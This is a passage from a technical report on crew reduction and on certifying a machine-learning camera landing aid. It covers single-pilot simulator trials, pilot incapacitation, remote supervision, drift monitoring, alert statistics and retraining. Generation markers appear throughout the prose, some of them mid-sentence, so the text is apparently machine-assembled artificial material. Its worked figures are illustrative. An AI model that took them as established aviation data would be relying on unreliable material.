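| Warning cleared | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

The two groups were about equally fast until the last step, which is not urgent. Most of the difference there came from one crew, which took 11 minutes. But one of the three pilots who had just woken judged himself unfit to act, and his captain completed the procedure alone.

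These results are weak evidence that sleepiness does no harm. All the resting pilots whose sleep the team recorded woke from light sleep, and Fischer and colleagues note that grogginess usually affects accuracy more than speed. The team had planned for ten crews but found only five in ten months, partly because it did not pay the pilots and the topic is politically sensitive. With so few crews, it could not test any difference statistically.

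The crews took about a minute to push the fire button, although they had trained for engine fires and had a clear warning. This suggests how long two people may take when they have to confirm a fault together before acting. Pilots have good reason to work deliberately in cruise, so the result does not predict how fast they would begin a go-around.

The pilots flying alone may have been the greater concern. Four of the five reported high levels of fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They were not allowed coffee or food during the experiment, which probably made the fatigue worse. No crew flew the same scenario with both pilots on duty throughout. A German news report, *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, describes a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, in which three in four pilots reported such microsleeps.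 Fatigue is therefore already a problem in two-pilot crews, where one pilot can notice if the other falls asleep.

### Deciding alone

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the second experiment, which took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew one scenario in which a passenger became gradually more ill off the coast of Portugal and another in which two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic. The co-pilot flew alone while the captain took a simulated rest break in a briefing room or coffee bar, without sleeping.

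In the first scenario, captains were back in their seats between 69 seconds and 3 minutes 35 seconds after the call. A researcher escorted them and timed their return, so these times depended more on the set-up than on the pilots. Under the trial's rules, captains then had to stay out of all decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for the grogginess that real sleep would have caused.

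Five of the nine captains did not wait as instructed in the medical scenario, and six did not in the hydraulic one. They calculated landing distances, for example, or helped choose the airport. Several pilots called the fixed delay artificial. A safety case that assumes captains will only watch an emergency for fifteen minutes therefore relies on behaviour that most of these experienced captains did not show, even in a simulator.

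Co-pilots had to decide alone or lose time waiting for the captain. In eight of the 18 runs, they began a diversion before the captain could take part, and four of those crews later chose a different airport. One co-pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed it, and found the mistake only when the two pilots reviewed the plan. Another waited for the captain and continued towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, while the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

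In the medical scenario, four co-pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, while the other five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Niedermeier and Buch found that those who called early tended to have less work to do alone. A landing aid's crew would face a similar decision if the aid's performance declined gradually, but would have seconds rather than minutes to make it.

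The experiment also partly supported the manufacturers' case. All the co-pilots completed the hydraulic checklists alone, and most captains said the A350's displays made it easy to catch up. But three of the nine co-pilots rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10, and pilots warned that older aircraft would have been much harder to manage. The displays also named the fault, whereas Zon and Roelen consider unannounced failures, such as a plausible but false satellite position, the hardest to detect. A landing aid that misplaces the runway by 50 metres would belong in that group.

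### What the second pilot provides

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, according to the studies that Zon and Roelen reviewed. An airliner at 450 knots covers about 260 nautical miles in that time. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask within that time.

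A colleague also notices when a pilot can no longer fly. In a 1971 simulation, crew members took 90 seconds on average, and between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen treat that average as the standard for an automatic detector, and found no existing equipment that could match a human. For example, cameras can measure eyelid movement but may not work reliably when the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes.

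Ninety seconds would be too slow for a landing, because the landing aid's whole approach, from 3 nautical miles out to 0.08 nautical miles, takes about 81 seconds at 130 knots. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) conclude in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that near the ground, detection would have to be almost immediate, or the aircraft would need its own protection against leaving safe flight.

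Their figures also indicate roughly how often the second pilot matters. In a survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one in 200 rest periods of two and a half hours. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", so many of these cases may have been ordinary tiredness.

US accident records from 1980 to 1989 include 51 pilot incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Fifty-one recoveries without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, but the contrast with single-pilot flights is still striking. The charter aircraft had less automation than a modern airliner, so the comparison may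 exaggerate the risk of flying an airliner alone today.

The last loss is the cross-check, in which one pilot reviews the other's actions and decisions. Zon and Roelen expect that software could check some predictable tasks, but found no substitute for the rest of the cross-check. Pilots can check their own work, but a pilot who has misunderstood the situation is likely to repeat the misunderstanding.

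The researchers concluded that the concept could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal operations. Manufacturers had told them that the new aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but gave no details of how the systems worked or how well. The study therefore could not test the equipment that was supposed to replace the second pilot. Its result is a strong argument against removing the second pilot from today's cockpits, but a much weaker argument against doing so in future ones.

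### The dispute over smaller crews

Manufacturers argue that advanced automation, combined with new procedures and training, could make it safe to have only one pilot at the controls during cruise. Airbus has tested related technology in a project called DragonFly. FlightGlobal reported that flights with an A350 began in July 2022 and covered automated diversion, landing and taxiing, including help after a pilot's simulated incapacitation. The system combined nose cameras and other sensors with software that interprets the images. If such a system contained learned components, the case for a smaller crew would depend partly on the kind of component whose errors a full crew is supposed to catch.

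Pilots' associations reject the concept. In August 2025 the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to ICAO's assembly. They argue that the proposal serves economic aims and solves no safety problem, and that lone flying would deprive junior pilots of the chance to learn from senior ones. In the A320 trial's debriefings, both pilots who had flown and pilots who had rested raised the same concern about learning.

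The federations have an interest in pilots' jobs, but the study supports much of their factual case. It does not support their claim that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels". The researchers found that nobody could yet demonstrate equal safety, but they did not measure a higher risk. The economic argument is also less settled than either side implies. Zon and Roelen expect little financial benefit unless regulators also let two-pilot crews fly longer hours.

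EASA accepted the result, which it said it had expected. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to prove it first in flights with two pilots. Starting with two pilots makes sense because the second can catch the new equipment's mistakes while evidence about it accumulates. But good results with two pilots will not show how one pilot would manage with the same equipment, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, so regulators would still need single-pilot trials.

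In the press article *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, Gilbert presented the finding as a conclusion about single-pilot flights, although EASA's statement concerned cruise flight with a second pilot resting. The agency had kept public communication to a minimum. According to Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, EASA asked the project in September 2023 to stop updating its website, and the project avoided public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, and pilots' and controllers' associations took part in the project's consultation group.

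Since then, regulators have become more cautious about lone pilots. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The decision affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. These older jets are weak evidence about a future airliner, but the breaches are relevant because, as in the A350 trial, the safety case depended on rules that many pilots did not follow.

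The International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign "Safety Starts with 2" on 6 December 2026, according to its announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The federation's member unions had voted in October 2024 to oppose any reduction in crews.

### Supervising from the ground

The supervisor who might take over an uncrewed aircraft works from a ground station. EASA's proposed guidance for its highest level of automation includes this arrangement. The supervisor needs the same five things as a pilot on board, but distance makes most of them harder to provide.

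The delay in the radio link is the most obvious difference, though often not the largest. A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, travels at least 72,000 kilometres. A picture therefore takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground, and a command takes as long to return. Processing adds more delay. The landing aid's aircraft descends less than 2 metres in half a second, so a supervisor could still order a go-around. Steering by hand close to the ground would be much harder, because each correction would arrive after the aircraft had moved.

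Awareness of the aircraft's condition is a greater problem. A remote supervisor cannot detect vibration, smoke or a change in engine sound unless the aircraft has a sensor for it. The control settings on the ground may also not match the state of the aircraft. In April 2006 the pilot of a US border-patrol Predator B drone switched to a second console after the first froze. The NTSB found that he had not followed the checklist for matching the controls. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, and the drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona.

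Operators would save the most money if one person supervised many aircraft, but then the supervisor may be busy when an alert arrives. Suppose each aircraft needs five minutes of attention once every ten hours, at independent times. A supervisor with ten aircraft would already be dealing with another aircraft when about 7 per cent of alerts arrived. With 30 aircraft, the figure would be about 22 per cent.

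Those figures are optimistic because alerts are not independent. All the aircraft run the same network, so haze at one airport may set off alerts on several of them within a few minutes. The supervisor would then receive the most calls in conditions nobody had anticipated. Operators could limit how many aircraft one person supervises on approach to the same airport, or keep spare supervisors ready, though both measures reduce the savings.

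The link can also fail altogether, so the aircraft must be able to choose and fly a fallback by itself. At 200 feet it has 12 seconds or less to begin a climb, so it should not wait for instructions from the ground even when the link is working. A remote supervisor can help more after the aircraft has climbed away, by checking the weather, choosing another airport and keeping other aircraft from attempting the same approach.

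## Keeping the envelope valid in service

Every figure in the landing aid's failure-rate budget describes conditions at the time of approval. The runways, cameras and traffic around the aid change afterwards, so q, p_in and m can all drift even though the network stays the same.

### How conditions change after approval

Airlines open routes to airports missing from the training images. Airports repaint markings, move thresholds and replace halogen lamps with LEDs, which can appear to flicker on camera. Controllers may reduce the spacing between arrivals, so more images show another aircraft still on the runway. A steeper approach path, introduced to reduce noise, may be within the written limits but at an angle for which the developers have few images.

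The aircraft also changes in service. Hodge and colleagues list cameras that begin to blur, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, and mix-ups between Celsius and Fahrenheit in software. If a mechanic fits a new lens with a focal length 1 per cent shorter than the old one, the runway looks 1 per cent smaller. Unless somebody updates the recorded focal length, the solver places the aircraft about 56 metres too far away at three nautical miles. The network still finds every corner correctly, so a monitor that checks the image or the network would probably miss the error.

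Jamming blocks the satellite navigation signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. In both cases, crews depend more on the camera, while the ODD monitor loses the position it uses to check the limits. Engineers also lose their best reference for judging afterwards how accurate the camera was. EASA warns that a machine-learning system's protection against deliberate attacks may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

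A shift can break the budget without a single approach leaving the envelope. In an earlier example, haze affected one approach in 100 and caused 3 of the 5 dangerous outputs per million inside the envelope. That is 3 dangerous outputs in 10,000 hazy approaches. If new routes raise the share of hazy approaches to 3 per cent, then

p_in = 0.03 × 0.0003 + 0.97 × 0.000002 ≈ 0.000011.

Errors inside the envelope alone reach 11 in a million, which exceeds the target of 10 in a million. The ODD monitor would not raise an alert, because haze is an approved condition.

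### What to record and compare

In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to identify in advance which data to record, and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The data should reveal trends that might erode safety margins and show whether the assumptions about the operational design domain still hold. For aircraft, EASA suggests treating these evaluations like certification maintenance requirements, the periodic checks that engineers derive from a safety analysis. It also suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with in-service data.

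Storing everything would be expensive. At three megabytes a frame, the 2,400 frames of one approach take up about 7 gigabytes uncompressed. A practical compromise would be to record:

- for every frame, the predicted corners and their margins, the estimated position, the monitors' scores and the readings of other sensors, which would take about half a megabyte per approach;
- one image a second from every approach, or about 240 megabytes;
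- every image from approaches with an alert;
- the versions of the network, camera, lens settings and runway database.

The images from uneventful approaches matter because an archive of alerts would contain only what the monitor already finds suspicious.

Engineers can then sort the approaches by airport, light, visibility and angle, and compare each group's share with its share in the training and test data. A group that is common in service but scarce in training needs more images. If they know a group's error rate, they can recalculate p_in, as in the haze example. They can also compare the images themselves by brightness, sharp edges and the network's internal values. Synthetic training images will differ from real ones from the first day, so the first few months of service are a better baseline for detecting later changes.

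### Why labels arrive late or never

These comparisons show that inputs have changed, but not whether the network now makes more mistakes. Finding that out requires the correct answer for each approach. After an ordinary landing, software can calculate that answer from satellite and inertial records, but dangerous errors are harder to count.

Dangerous outputs rarely get past the monitor. The 500 aircraft in the earlier example each make four landings a day, or 2,000 in total. At the target rate, one dangerous output gets past the monitor every 50 days, and half of those occur outside the envelope. If m doubled, the fleet would have one extra case every 100 days.

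People may also correct an error without reporting it. For example, a pilot who can see the runway steers back to the centreline and records a normal landing. Jamming can also remove the satellite record when the camera matters most.

An alert can prevent anyone from learning whether it was correct. Embraer's runway-overrun alerting system compares the runway available with the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking ability during the final approach. In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation reported in *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* that EASA had approved it for Embraer's E2 airliners. If the pilot goes around after an alert, nobody finds out whether the aircraft would have overrun. Engineers can count missed warnings much more easily than false ones, because a landing without an alert shows whether the runway was long enough.

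### Counting alerts

Alerts need no labels, so a fleet operator can count them at once. The landing aid's monitor normally raises an alert on 1.1 per cent of approaches, which gives about 110 in 10,000. If approaches are independent, the standard deviation of that count is

√(10,000 × 0.011 × 0.989) ≈ 10.4.

A count of 150 is (150 − 110) / 10.4 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 6,000 periods, so the operator should investigate.

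The calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal rate accurately. If the 1.1 per cent comes from only one earlier set of 10,000 approaches, that figure is uncertain too, and the gap shrinks to about 2.5 standard deviations. Clustered alerts also weaken the test. If alerts always came in groups of four, because several aircraft land through the same patch of haze, the standard deviation would double and 150 alerts would be only 1.9 standard deviations above normal. Operators can allow for this by measuring how much the count has varied in the past.

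A high alert count has at least two possible causes. If all the extra alerts come from approaches outside the envelope, q has risen about fivefold and the rate of dangerous outputs is about three times the target. But if a harmless change in lighting has raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.4 per cent, the main effect is more go-arounds. Engineers have to look at the images to find out which it is.

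The test can also miss serious changes. If q doubles, the rate of dangerous outputs exceeds the target by half, but the expected count rises only from 110 to about 119. The expected excess would reach three standard deviations only after about 105,000 approaches, or 53 days of flying. The count may not change at all if the monitor fails to detect the new condition, as the out-of-distribution monitor mostly did with frosted blur.

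Counting alerts separately for each airport and aircraft makes local changes easier to detect. An airport with 200 of the 10,000 approaches should have about two alerts. Ten alerts there would be a one-in-10,000 event, but the eight extra would not stand out in the fleet's total. An operator that checks hundreds of airports and aircraft every week will see some high counts by chance, so it should set stricter thresholds for these counts. It should also investigate unusually low counts, since a sudden fall may mean a monitor has stopped working.

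### Restrict, retrain or withdraw

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers prepare an update strategy, which sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause. Aviation already has a legal procedure for this. As EASA notes, European manufacturers must collect and investigate reports of possible unsafe conditions, and the agency can order corrections through an airworthiness directive. For the landing aid, the main choices are:

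| Response | What the developer must show again |
|---|---|
| Restrict the envelope | Crews or monitors can recognise the excluded condition in time. The budget still holds with a larger q, and the fallback can handle the extra approaches. |
| Add data and retrain | The new network meets every requirement in old conditions as well as new ones, and its monitors and margins work with it. |
| Withdraw the function | The aircraft and its crews can operate safely without the aid. |

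Restricting the envelope is usually the best first step because it is quick. Suppose the rate of dangerous outputs has risen to three times the target and retraining takes 90 days. With no other change, the fleet would produce between five and six dangerous outputs in that time, compared with about two at the target rate. But a ban on landing in haze achieves little if no instrument measures haze and pilots disagree about what counts as haze.

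Withdrawing the aid becomes harder as people come to depend on it. After several years, crews may have had less practice without it, and an airport may have removed its radio beams. To keep withdrawal possible, operators need to maintain both crew practice and the beams.

Retraining requires the most new evidence, because any weight may change and the new network may fail on images the old one handled well. Developers must set the activation ranges again, recalibrate the margins and measure the monitor's miss rate on the new network's errors. The FAA points out that this work limits how often a developer can issue updates, and it wants assurance methods in proportion to the revision.

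Because the landing aid's network only interprets images, developers can replace much of the flight testing of a new version by running it on 300,000 archived approaches. They must keep those approaches out of the training data. If they try 20 versions and choose the one with the best score, they also need fresh approaches for the final test, because that score may be partly due to luck. Replay is also limited because the archive contains few examples of the condition that prompted the retraining, and because aircraft flew the recorded paths with the old network and may fly different ones with the new network.

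### Learned and learning systems

A network that adapted in flight, which the FAA would call a "learning" system rather than a "learned" one, could respond to a shift without waiting for an update. But nobody could assess each version before it flew, so developers would have to assure the learning process itself. The FAA warns that such a system may learn something inaccurate or adapt in ways that make it worse, and says new regulations may be necessary, for example to require recurrent certification.

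If each of the 500 aircraft adjusted its own landing-aid network after every landing, the fleet would have 500 different networks by the end of the first day, each with evidence from only four approaches. The networks would also need correct answers to learn from, and one that used satellite positions as those answers could learn from a spoofed position.

EASA's proposed rules do not, for now, allow certified systems to learn continuously in operation, the agency explains in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*. Developers may retrain them offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Organisations must also define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The draft industry standard likewise covers only frozen models.

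Early approvals follow this pattern. In December 2025, ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, announced a special condition for Embraer's overrun alerts. ANAC describes the system's neural networks as "frozen" and limited to warning the pilot. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that continuous safety assessment would support a traffic-detection system once it was in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

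A frozen model repeats the same mistake on every aircraft until it is updated. Freezing still seems better than unsupervised change, provided somebody monitors the fleet. EASA's guidance leaves much of the detail to developers, and the agency expects best practices to emerge from experience. In its September conference paper, EASA advises other authorities to ask applicants about monitoring after deployment before discussing detailed routes to approval.

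### Widening the envelope in stages

Fleet data can also justify a wider envelope. The safest way to start is to have the component process real images alongside the existing system without sending its output to the crew or the autopilot. Later stages give it more influence.

| Stage | What it can add about rare inputs |
|---|---|
| Runs without authority | How often unusual conditions occur, and how the network and monitor respond to them |
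| Displays the runway to pilots who can already see it | Whether crews notice alerts and respond correctly |
| Guides the autopilot while a second guidance source is working | How errors alter the flight path, and so the images that follow |
| Guides the autopilot alone, within the approved envelope | How well the monitor, fallback and crew work together |

The first stage is the best source of evidence about unanticipated inputs. Because the output has no effect, the aid can run in snow, at night and on unfamiliar runways, where it is not yet permitted to guide anyone. It therefore encounters unlisted conditions as often as they occur. The example fleet would need 300 days to fly the 600,000 approaches required to test the monitor's 2.5 per cent limit in ordinary service.

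The evidence about any single rare condition is much thinner. After 300,000 approaches without a dangerous output, the position would be:

| Frequency of the condition | Expected appearances | Failure rate still possible in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3 | Up to 100%, since it has probably never appeared |

The clean record still puts an upper bound of about one in 100,000 on the total rate, because rare conditions add little to that rate. But the bound no longer applies if an airline moves its aircraft to a region where a condition that was previously one in a million is common.

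A trial in which the aid has no authority has other gaps. The aid's output must be compared with an independent position measurement, so most of the useful data will come from airports with good radio guidance, whose runways may be better marked than those where crews need the aid. Pilots or existing systems keep the aircraft close to the correct path, so the trial does not show what happens when the aid's errors lead the aircraft away from it. The trial also provides no evidence about alerts, because crews receive none.

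Regulators support gradual introduction but do not generally require such a trial. The FAA suggests gaining early experience on experimental aircraft and small drones. EASA's concept paper calls for an overlap period at entry into service only for AI used in training. For the landing aid, an overlap seems worth requiring at each new type of airport and for each new condition.

Even then, widening the envelope would be slow. Suppose dusk accounts for 5 per cent of the fleet's approaches, and the developer wants to show that adding it would contribute no more than 2 dangerous outputs per million approaches overall. By the 3/n rule, that takes 75,000 dusk approaches without a dangerous output, or about two years of flying. Before then, the developer could allow the aid to guide aircraft at dusk where a second guidance source is working, and continue collecting evidence before relying on the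 camera alone. If it retrains the network during those two years, it can test the new version on the archived images, but it needs new flights to learn how that version behaves when it guides the aircraft.
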